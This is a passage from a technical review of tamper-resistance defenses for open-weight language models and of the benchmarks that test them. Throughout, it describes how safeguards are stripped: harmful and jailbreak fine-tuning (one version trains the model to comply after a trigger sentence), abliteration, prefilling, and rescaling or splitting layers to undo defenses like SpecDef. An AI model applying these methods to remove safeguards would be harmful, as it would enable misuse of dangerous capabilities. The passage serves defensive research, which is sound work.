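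Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever a separate test shows robustness falling. This prevented the collapse in a modified training method, but not in the plain one-step training that Pan used for these measurements. The separate test also has to be strong enough to detect the drop. Accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the model.

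### Raising the curvature on purpose

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues ask how much protection a defender can get by deliberately disrupting optimization. They consider three ways to slow an attacker down. The defender could trap the attacker in a bad solution, but such traps are rare and hard to find. The defender could also move the weights far from any harmful solution, but this is difficult because pretrained weights are already close to the solutions for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss.

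For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only gradients is sure to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps. Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ is the solution, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, so it is at least as large as the greatest curvature. Quadrupling $L$ roughly doubles the number of steps. But the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, and a particular attack may need fewer, as the one-weight attacker does with exactly the right learning rate.

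With two weights, a steep direction can slow progress in a shallow one. If the curvatures are 2,500 and 1, the learning rate must stay below $2/2{,}500=0.0008$ or the steep weight diverges. At that limit, the shallow weight shrinks by less than 0.1% per step and takes about 2,900 steps to fall to 0.1. Without the steep direction, a learning rate of 1 would bring the shallow weight to zero in one step.

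SpecDef creates steep directions without changing the model's outputs. It relies on singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging a weight matrix's top singular value raises a lower limit on the curvature of the whole loss, as long as the matrix is reasonably well aligned with the rest of the network. The method takes a few layers and, for each weight matrix $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, multiplies the largest singular values in $\Sigma$ by a factor $\alpha$ to give $\tilde\Sigma$. It then adds a layer $C$ that reverses the effect:

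$$W'=U\tilde\Sigma V^\top,\qquad C=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top,\qquad CW'=U\Sigma V^\top=W.$$

The procedure uses no training and no simulated attacker. It took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model, and even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on standard tests changed by about a point at most. Rosati and colleagues applied it to a Llama model that had already unlearned hazardous biology. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, every relearning attack broke the model within about ten steps, at all five learning rates from the earlier relearning comparison.

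A smaller $\alpha$ can help the attacker, as a curvature of 25 did in the one-weight example. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, attacks on the undefended model took 293 steps to succeed. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, they ended after 33 steps on average, with a harmfulness score of 67%, although at least one run broke the model. Every run broke the model only when $\alpha$ was a million, and the score was then 4%.

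### What an informed attacker can do

Someone who recognizes SpecDef can multiply $C$ and $W'$ together to recover the original matrix. A defender might disguise the change, so Rosati and colleagues also analyze a more general attack. Suppose the largest singular value in a layer is $M$. The attacker replaces the layer with two whose largest singular values are $r$ and $M/r$. The larger of these is smallest when $r=\sqrt M$. With $k$ layers, each needs a largest singular value of only $M^{1/k}$. For a network of $n$ layers, this adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers, a number proportional to the size of the model.

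The computation an attacker needs rises much more slowly than $\alpha$. Three layers can split a factor of a million into 100 each, and if the defender raises the factor to a trillion, six layers are enough. When Rosati and colleagues defended a single layer with $\alpha$ at a billion, adding three layers let the attack succeed in 30 steps. Defending every layer of a small, 360-million-parameter model made the attack require more computation. With $\alpha$ at ten million, the attacker had to make the defended model about ten times larger, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

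The theorem about the resources this attack needs applies to defenses that raise the curvature by enlarging weight matrices. A second theorem is meant to show that only enlarging weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. It assumes that the network's inputs are bounded and that the simple functions between its layers do not have large first or second derivatives. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to transformers under further technical conditions. Their definition covers only defenses that leave the model's outputs almost unchanged, and they consider only defenses that slow training on all data, not those that slow it only on harmful data.

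In their main text, they claim more broadly that any defense designed to maximize an attacker's training time is open to this attack. Their appendix does not support this for TAR, RepNoise or the unlearning methods they examined, which do not enlarge the weight matrices. They acknowledge in the appendix that the theory does not rule out these defenses as a class, so the evidence against them comes from experiments. A defense that really removed the knowledge would also fall outside the theorem, because its protection would not depend on slow training.

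Rosati and colleagues separate *safety*, which concerns users with no harmful intent, from *security*, which concerns deliberate attackers. They recommend SpecDef only for safety, for example to stop people from removing safeguards by accident. Even then it has a serious drawback, because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and many people choose open-weight models to fine-tune them. For security, they argue that higher computing costs would deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state trying to develop weapons.

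## Simulating more attackers, or none

When an attack breaks a defense, the defender can add that attack to the inner loop and train again. If defenses fail because their simulations are too narrow, enough rounds of retraining should fix them. The TAR paper tests the effect of one such round.

### Adding one attacker to TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR with and without a two-stage attacker, which switches from harmless text to biology partway through. They added this attacker because attacks that mixed the two kinds of text broke early versions of the defense. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions after mixed attacks and after all other attacks.

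| Test attacks | TAR without the two-stage attacker | TAR with it |
|---|---|---|
| The two that mix both kinds of text | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| All 26 | 44.9% | 35.2% |
| The other 24 | 43.8% | 35.7% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. If the new attacker had helped only against the two mixed attacks, the overall average would have fallen by about two points instead of nearly ten.

The patch worked and also protected against other attacks, though it is harder to say how broadly. Of the other 24 attacks, 18 train all the weights on a biology collection that the simulation also used, and differ mainly in their optimizer, schedule, batch size or learning rate. Tamirisa and colleagues had also added some test attacks because those attacks broke intermediate versions of TAR, so they had already used part of the test to improve the defense. We can only guess whether similar patches would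 fix TAR's weakness against LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates, because the simulation included neither.

Lengthening the simulation had a more predictable effect. As described earlier, longer simulations made TAR's protection last longer, even against biology text kept out of training. A defender can get more of this kind of protection by using more computation.

Kinds of attack do not fall on a scale in the same way, and each choice open to the attacker multiplies their number. Three optimizers, four learning rates, three schedules and three datasets, each with or without LoRA, make 216 combinations. Over 750 rounds of training, TAR uses each of its six simulated attackers about 125 times, but with 216 it would use each only three or four times. A defender may not need to simulate them all, since protection against one attack can extend to similar ones, but the defender has to guess how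 far.

In the one-weight example, patching only moves the weak point to a lower learning rate. A curvature of $h=25$ stopped an attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 but not those with rates of 0.04 and 0.01. Suppose the defender adds both to the simulation and settles on $h=250$. All three attackers now diverge, because each step multiplies their weights by $-24$, $-9$ and $-1.5$ respectively. But an attacker with a rate of 0.004 reaches zero in one step. If the defender adds that rate too, a still lower one would work, so patching ends only if there is a lowest usable learning rate and the defender has covered it.

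### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

In all of these changes, the attacker still fine-tunes the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* used abliteration and prefilling, the two attacks described earlier that involve no fine-tuning. The researchers retrained TAR and SEAM to protect the refusals of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The table shows how often harmful requests from three sets succeeded before and after abliteration.

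| | No added defense | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Prefilling alone added less than ten points in every case. TAR's rate on HarmBench was 29% before any attack, an exception to the starting rate of under 10% mentioned earlier.

TAR held up better than SEAM here, but its advantage is less certain than the table suggests. The 33% is probably too low, because the paper also reports 77% for what appears to be the same attack on TAR with HarmBench, and 52% for a weaker version that tried only five settings. On a small Gemma model, abliteration succeeded 76% of the time against TAR and 80% against SEAM. TAR had also damaged the Llama model, which scored 47% on general knowledge, compared with 68% for the ordinary version. Some attacks may have failed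 because the model could no longer write a useful answer to anything.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer, which also gave the automated judge 96 chances to make a mistake. However, ten versions chosen in advance using other requests achieved, on average, 85% of the full success rate, so the search was not the main reason for the high scores.

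These results do not contradict the claims of TAR's designers, who considered only attackers who fine-tune. Abliteration is a borderline case because it changes the weights, which the designers call tampering, but without fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit attackers to fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for safeguards on refusals, assumes that attackers have full access to the weights and internal representations. Abliteration is a fair test under that wider threat model, and both defenses do badly on it.

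The researchers responded by adding the new attack to the inner loop. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the edit at whichever layer it does the most damage, then trains the model to assign low probability to harmful answers after the edit. ART can be added to an existing defense. The next table gives success rates on BeaverTails for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers used a different judge for this comparison, so the figures don't match the ones above.

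| | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, so what the model learned from one class of attack did not carry over to the other. TAR gave a little protection in the other direction. Combining the two gave partial protection against both, but the attacks still succeeded 43% and 67% of the time. SEAM barely reduced the success of fine-tuning in this test, which used 100 harmful examples mixed with 900 harmless ones, so it looks weak in general rather than overfitted, at least as retrained here.

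The researchers estimate that ART reduced the success of the new attacks by 10–20% overall, though some individual drops were larger. On the small Gemma model, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. The test also used the same kind of edit as the simulation, so it doesn't show whether ART resists a different one. TAR was tested for this kind of weakness earlier, with a different learning rate.

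*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found similar weaknesses in three other models: an ordinary Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, which had learned safe behavior during its original training instead of afterwards. Attacks through prompts and internal representations substantially increased harmful answers. The study recommends that developers test models before release against tampering with prompts, representations and weights.

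### Training image classifiers against several attacks

Researchers who protect image classifiers faced the same choice years earlier. Adversarial training usually limits the simulated attacker in a single way. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to any one pixel value, an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of all the changes, and an $\ell_2$ limit caps the length of the change as a whole. A defender who wants to cover all three can train against whichever does the most damage to each image:

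$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon_p}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon_p$ is the limit for changes of type $p$. One experiment on CIFAR-10 used limits of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. Each image consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 0.03 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the changes add up to 92, far above the $\ell_1$ limit. Changing a dozen values by as much as 1 stays within the $\ell_1$ limit but exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A defender who simulates only one of these two types therefore misses most of the changes the other allows.

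Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that training against one type of attack can even make a model more vulnerable to another. They proved that in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type must reduce robustness to another. They then trained classifiers of handwritten digits against all three types. Accuracy under attack was only 50%, well below that of separate models that were each trained and attacked with a single type. This was partly because the model had learned to obstruct the attacker's gradients, which training against more types of attack evidently does not prevent.

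Tramèr and Boneh lowered accuracy further with attacks that blend two types. Under the CIFAR-10 limits above, such an attack might change every value by 0.015 and half a dozen values by a large amount. A defender who had planned for both types would probably want to withstand this blend, since it uses only half of the allowance for each. A strict defender could still call it out of bounds, because it exceeds all three limits.

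How a defender combines the attackers also matters. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines three types of attack into one by considering a step of each type and taking the most damaging. Classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept 47.0% accuracy against all three types, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches. TAR draws at random from its six simulated attackers, which trains the model for the average attacker. Training against the worst of the six might protect the model better, but the defender would have to run all six in every round.

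*RAMP* (2024) notes that even for image classifiers, defenses of this kind take a long time to train because they compute several attacks for each image. It also measures robustness to unseen attacks and ordinary image damage separately from robustness to the attack types used in training, since success on one does not guarantee success on the other. Latent adversarial training, described earlier, is designed to defend against unseen attacks directly, with mixed results.

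### Keeping the knowledge out

A defender can also stop simulating attackers and try to keep the model from ever learning what an attacker wants. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

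They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text for 10,000 steps, twenty times as many as in TAR's revised tests. Two of the four runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted the whole attack. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training. In their own experiments, they compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, and with circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation and others had found weaknesses in it.

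Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but restored no knowledge in the filtered models. Because harmless text had restored knowledge in TAR models, its failure to do so here is good evidence that filtering kept the knowledge out rather than hiding it.

Filtering can't overfit to a simulated attacker because it doesn't use one, but it has other limits. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. An attacker could supply such text through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking blocked attacks that relied only on supplied text, but no combination of defenses withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

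Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. In earlier studies, removing toxic and harmful text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate through prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent either. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that abliteration easily defeated models whose original training had included only rewritten text or only examples of refusal. Models trained with a combination of filtering, rewriting, labels and refusals held up better.

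Even filtering out facts requires deciding which documents are dangerous enough to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents throws away good data. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

O'Brien and colleagues used the same learning rate in all their fine-tuning attacks, and they expect that other attacks could extract more. They also acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good data will be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

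### The filtered model after rescaling

In their October 2026 paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues challenged the result. They rescaled the attention matrices by a factor $\alpha$, as described earlier, which changes how fine-tuning proceeds but not the model's outputs. They then trained the strictly filtered and unfiltered models on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 others.

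| | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions | Steps to reach 60% in training (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, $\alpha=1/24$ | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, $\alpha=8$ | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original findings of tamper resistance were "simply artifacts of the parameterization," meaning the way the weights represent the model.

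That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The training score includes questions whose answers the model may only have memorized. On new questions, rescaling narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6 but did not close it. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because a different choice of 100 test questions could shift a score by about five points. Rosati and colleagues used three random seeds, but these changed only the order of the training examples, not the test questions.

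The comparison was also uneven, because they report a filtered model rescaled to learn faster but no unfiltered model rescaled in the same way. An attacker could speed up either one, so we can't tell how much of an advantage filtering leaves until someone compares both at their best scaling.

A model can also get many WMDP questions right without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and for their own tests they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer correctly from the answer choices alone. Rosati and colleagues used all 1,273. The filtered model's 45.3% is about what the longest-answer rule would give, so some of what the models learned in this attack may have been how to guess. The attack was also far shorter than the original and used exam questions instead of scientific text, so it does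 not directly test the claim about 10,000 steps.

Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this training budget, and say that filtering can still be useful. Their mathematical argument is sounder than the experiment. They show that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it will be slow to learn it. Suppose that an input $X$ is $-1$ or $1$, the correct answer is $Y=X$, and the model predicts $aX$. If training used no examples of this task and left $a=0$, the prediction is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives

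$$a\;\leftarrow\;0-(0-1)=1,$$

and the model is now always right. It had never learned the task, but its input already contained everything it needed to learn it immediately. A real model trained on harmless biology might likewise be well prepared for the dangerous kind, though not to this extreme.

### Training against the subject from the start

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering, still without simulating an attacker. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they used some of the filtered documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

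They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted new papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For each model, they gave the attacker the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
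| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about twenty times as resistant as filtering alone. RMU, applied after training with the same amount of medical text, added little resistance at any model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's original training data, and every model in the comparison eventually recovered.

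Filtering lasted for only 0.10 million tokens here but for 305 million in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues. The tests used different models, subjects and filters, and they also measured recovery differently. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict them better, long before it can answer difficult questions about them. Claims about how long a defense lasts are hard to compare unless they are based on the same measure.

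Glarou and Jaggi also found that a model's performance before an attack can be a misleading guide to how well it will resist one. In one variant, suppression and ordinary training shared the optimizer's running averages. This raised the smallest model's loss on medicine before the attack by 11.0 instead of 0.5. Yet the model was no harder to attack, and nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the attack's first few steps.

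They trained each model only once and attacked the models only by fine-tuning them on medical papers. They did not try rescaling the weights first, so their results don't show how much of the added resistance an attacker could remove that way.

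## Benchmarks that search for the strongest attack

Developers of defenses often report that a protected model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues observed that in other researchers' tests, even the best defenses last only several hundred. Developers also choose their own attacks, data and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Saad Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench*, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026, to run the same attacks on every model and search for the most damaging version of each attack.

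### Nine attacks with forty trials each

They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended. The table lists the nine attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning of all weights | 128 examples of text from books |
| Harmless fine-tuning with LoRA | the same |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 64 harmful requests with obedient answers |
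| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | the same |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 300 harmful examples translated into French |
| Jailbreak-tuning (three versions) | 5,000 examples, of which 2% are harmful and contain a jailbreak phrase |
| Embedding attack | 20 artificial tokens, optimized to draw out harmful answers |

The harmless attacks simulate people who weaken a safeguard by accident. Jailbreak-tuning comes from research on companies that fine-tune models for customers and screen the customers' data, so nearly all of its examples are benign. In one version, every harmful request begins with a sentence stating the current year, and the model learns to comply when that sentence appears.

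For each model and each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings. The learning rate could range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and most attacks could last from 16 to 512 steps. The search also varied the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the format of the conversation. It used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones.

Each attacked model received a StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1. An automated judge decides whether the model refused a harmful request and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing the answer was.

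### Why the attacked model must still work

A search that only maximizes the harmfulness score can end with a model that no longer works properly. In one case, fine-tuning raised the score of a defended Llama model but reduced its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 40% to zero. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer choices per question, and the model has to reason in writing before choosing one. A model that gets every question wrong is unlikely to give an attacker correct instructions, even if it sounds confident.

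The benchmark therefore discards any trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy falls more than 10% below the model's accuracy before the attack. It then reports the highest harmfulness score among the remaining trials.

The limit also prevents a defense from looking worse than it is. Against SEAM, for example, an attack that ruins the model counts as a failed attack. But the limit may be too strict for an attacker with a single dangerous project. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10% to 20%, the harmfulness scores of several models rose considerably.

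The accuracy figures are also imprecise. They come from 140 questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and chance can decide whether a borderline trial passes.

### The worst attack and the average attack

All 21 models, including the five with added defenses, failed badly under at least one attack, with worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning usually did the most damage, although only 100 of its 5,000 examples were harmful. Harmless fine-tuning also tended to weaken safeguards, but by less.

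An earlier version of the study shows how an average can mislead. One of the five defenses, Triplet, extends circuit breaking by training the model to separate its activations on harmful and harmless text. It lowered the average score over the malicious attacks by 0.25, but the score under the strongest attack by only 0.01. In a summary for ICLR 2026, the *TamperBench* team described Triplet as often the most robust defense. That may be true against someone who tries only one attack, but an attacker who tries them all does about as well as against the undefended model.

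Small models can also seem safer than they are. In the same version, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.69 under malicious attack, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The two refused about equally often, but the small model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

Training beyond the base model had no consistent effect. It lowered the average from 0.83 to 0.74 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but raised it from 0.70 to 0.77 for the Llama model of the same size. The base and instruction-trained Llama models refused at similar rates after the attacks. The higher score came mainly from better answers, because instruction training had made the model more useful, including to an attacker.

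### Which TAR model the benchmark tested

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model. An earlier version of the study reported a reduction of 0.21, so the estimate isn't very stable. Before any attack, TAR's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model and about 10% for guessing.

The limit on lost accuracy doesn't correct for this damage, because it compares the attacked model with the same model before the attack. TAR's accuracy is 18% before the attack and can end lower. Some of TAR's advantage may therefore come from answers that are too poor to be harmful. But this can't explain all of it, since in the earlier version TAR also refused 32% of requests after malicious attacks, compared with 15% for the undefended model.

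Whether this was a fair test depends on which TAR model Hossain and colleagues used. They say they downloaded the defended models released by each defense's designers, but they don't name the TAR version. TAR's designers released several and, in project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, ask evaluators to use the second biosecurity model. The hosting company Featherless has a page for another public version, *Llama 3 8B Instruct TAR Refusal*, which was trained to protect refusals.

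The benchmark probably used a biosecurity model, because its appendix explains the loss of accuracy by comparing it with the figures TAR's designers published for that model. The loss is also consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that the biosecurity models did very badly on tests that require written reasoning.

If so, the benchmark tested TAR on something it was never trained to protect. The biosecurity model was trained to suppress biology knowledge, not to keep refusing requests for, say, a threatening letter. Its high score after attack is a reason not to rely on it as a general safeguard, but it is not evidence that TAR overfitted.

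### Tuning a defense against a weakened attack

Another experiment in *TamperBench* is directly relevant to overfitting. A developer usually chooses a defense's settings, such as the length of Booster's simulated step, by attacking the defended model and keeping the settings that best resist the attack. This attack acts as a second simulated attacker, outside the training.

Hossain and colleagues made this second attacker deliberately weak. It could train for at most 64 steps, on data that was only 2% harmful. They tuned two defenses against it, Booster and a variant of TAR called TAR-V, and then tested them against a strong attack. For each tuned defense, they searched again for the best settings of both attacks, so neither defense could pass merely because the attack used settings chosen for another model.

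On Qwen3-8B, the weakened attack scored 0.56 without a defense and 0.07 with Booster. Under the strong attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82. A developer who ran only the weakened attack would have reported that Booster stopped almost all of it.

The defense did very well against the attack used to tune it and badly against the strong attack, which looks like overfitting. But the strong attack was also more powerful, and a defense can fail against a more powerful attack without having overfitted. Suppose Booster made every attack take five times as many steps. An attack that needs 40 steps on the ordinary model would then need 200 on the defended one. The defense would look unbreakable in a test limited to 64 steps and useless in a test of 512, although it had slowed every attack by the same factor.

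Two facts favor this second explanation. First, Booster simulates only one attack step, yet it still protected against the weakened attack, which had up to 64 steps, even after a new search for the attack's best settings. A defense fitted narrowly to its one-step simulation should have failed there. Second, Booster's designers had found that it helps less as the number of harmful examples grows, even when their share of the data stays the same, as would be expected if its protection gradually runs out.

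Neither fact settles the matter, because the tuning may still have picked settings that suit short attacks in particular. A third attack could distinguish between the explanations if it differed from the weakened attack in its data or method but did equal damage to the undefended model. One could build it by shortening the strong attack until it scores 0.56 on ordinary Qwen3-8B. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this attack.

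| | Weakened attack | Strong attack | Different attack, no stronger than the weakened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.56 | at least 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Booster, if its protection runs out | 0.07 | at least 0.82 | close to 0.07 |
| Booster, if it has overfitted | 0.07 | at least 0.82 | close to 0.56 |

Both explanations fit the measured results, so only the last column distinguishes them. It would also help to lengthen the weakened attack in stages, from 64 steps to 128 and upward, with the harmful share held at 2%, and then to raise the harmful share with the length held at 64 steps. This would show which change defeats the defense and how suddenly it fails.

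Whether Booster is useful in practice depends on the threat model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train for as long as they like, so the strong attack is a fair test for an open-weight model, and Booster fails it. But in Booster's own threat model, the company that runs the fine-tuning could enforce a limit of 64 steps, which would make the result of 0.07 useful.

The experiment provides less evidence about TAR because it used TAR-V, which comes from the published code for another defense, T-Vaccine. TAR-V's simulated attacker takes one step of plain gradient descent, whereas TAR's takes 64 steps with AdamW. When Hossain and colleagues applied the original TAR code to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran five attacks from the TAR paper, the average score fell only from 0.760 to 0.717. The full version therefore seems weak at protecting refusals, even against attacks that its designers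 chose.

A defense can also do badly in a benchmark because the benchmark's developers made errors when rebuilding it. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by repeating some of the original experiments. T-Vaccine held harmful answers to 7%, compared with the 15% its designers had reported. RSN-Tune, which retrains a small set of neurons on refusals, gave no measurable protection against harmless fine-tuning, but neither did its designers' own code. SDD, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, didn't have much effect until they raised the learning rate fortyfold.

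### What forty trials can miss

The highest score in a search is a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do, so a low score may only mean that the search missed the right settings. If 2% of the possible settings would break a model, 40 random trials have a 45% chance of missing all of them. If 5% would, the chance is 13%. A guided search should do better, but 40 trials are few when the LoRA attack with a set number of steps has 480 combinations of settings, not counting the learning rate. For a different attack, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that 20 sampled settings achieved only about two-thirds of the success of a full search.

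The search in *TamperBench* also looks for the most harmful model and applies the accuracy limit only afterwards. Many of its trials can therefore use settings that damage the model too much to meet the limit, leaving few valid results.

The search doesn't cover every choice an attacker can make. The listed settings don't include a warm-up, although Qi and colleagues' most reliable attack on TAR used one. The embedding attack's settings weren't searched, because one run took about as much computing as 40 trials of a fine-tuning attack. This may partly explain why the embedding attack had a relatively mild effect on the larger models.

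The search also used fixed training data, and the data may matter more than some of the search settings. In a separate test on a Llama model, adding two optimizers to the search didn't produce a stronger LoRA attack, but increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed how to choose modifications for a worst-case test as an open problem, and noted that the content of the data strongly affects an attack.

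The benchmark covers no model larger than 8 billion parameters. It measures refusals rather than knowledge, so it can't show how well unlearning or filtering training data would withstand the same search.

### Following the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the recovery of hazardous knowledge and add something that a before-and-after test leaves out. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. Safety at step $t$, written $S(t)$, is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability, $C(t)$, is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two and sum the product over the attack to get the tamper resistance integral:

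$$\mathrm{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

$T$ is the length of the attack. The published formula leaves out the division by $T$, but the reported scores all lie between 0.145 and 0.358, which makes sense only for an average over the run.

Suppose two models start with a safety of 0.75, end at 0.30, and keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. The first stays at 0.75 until step 400, while the second falls to 0.30 by step 100. A before-and-after test would give both the same result, but joining the measurements with straight lines gives the first model a score of 0.42 and the second 0.21. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found temporary recoveries during the attacks, so a single test at the end might catch a model at an unusually good or bad moment.

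They multiply safety and capability at each step, so a model gets credit only when it is both safe and capable at the same step. A model that was perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then capable but unsafe for the second, would score zero, whereas averaging each measure over the whole run and then multiplying would give it 0.25.

The benchmark tested eleven models with four attacks adapted from the TAR paper. Among the defended Llama models, latent adversarial training scored 0.321, circuit breaking 0.297 and TAR 0.145, the lowest of all eleven models. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. Latent adversarial training's lead of 0.005 over the undefended model means little, because changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

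TAR scored low because it lost capability, which averaged 0.144. Its safety averaged 0.917, meaning that it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Random guessing on four-choice questions would get 25% right, so TAR must often have failed to give a usable answer. Guessing would also earn a higher overall score than TAR's, about 0.19, with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25.

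An earlier benchmark, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used five input attacks and six that tampered with the model. In its tests, 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. The project's results page, *LLM GAT*, shows the same trade-off for TAR. After attack, TAR scored 0.36 for hazardous knowledge, while the other methods scored between 0.57 and 0.71. But its conversation score was 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the undefended model.

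TamperTest uses the same learning rate in all its main attacks instead of searching for the strongest attack. These attacks train every weight with AdamW at $2\times10^{-5}$, one of the two rates in TAR's own simulation. A defense overfitted to that rate could do well on TamperTest and still fail at a lower rate. Each test also has only 100 questions, and the largest models have 8 billion parameters.

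The integral measures how long a model resists attack on average, but an attacker can save a copy of the model every few steps and keep the most dangerous one. If the safeguard fails at step 200 and partly recovers by step 500, the recovery raises the model's score but doesn't stop the attacker from using the copy saved at step 200.

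## How to test whether a defense has overfitted to its attacker

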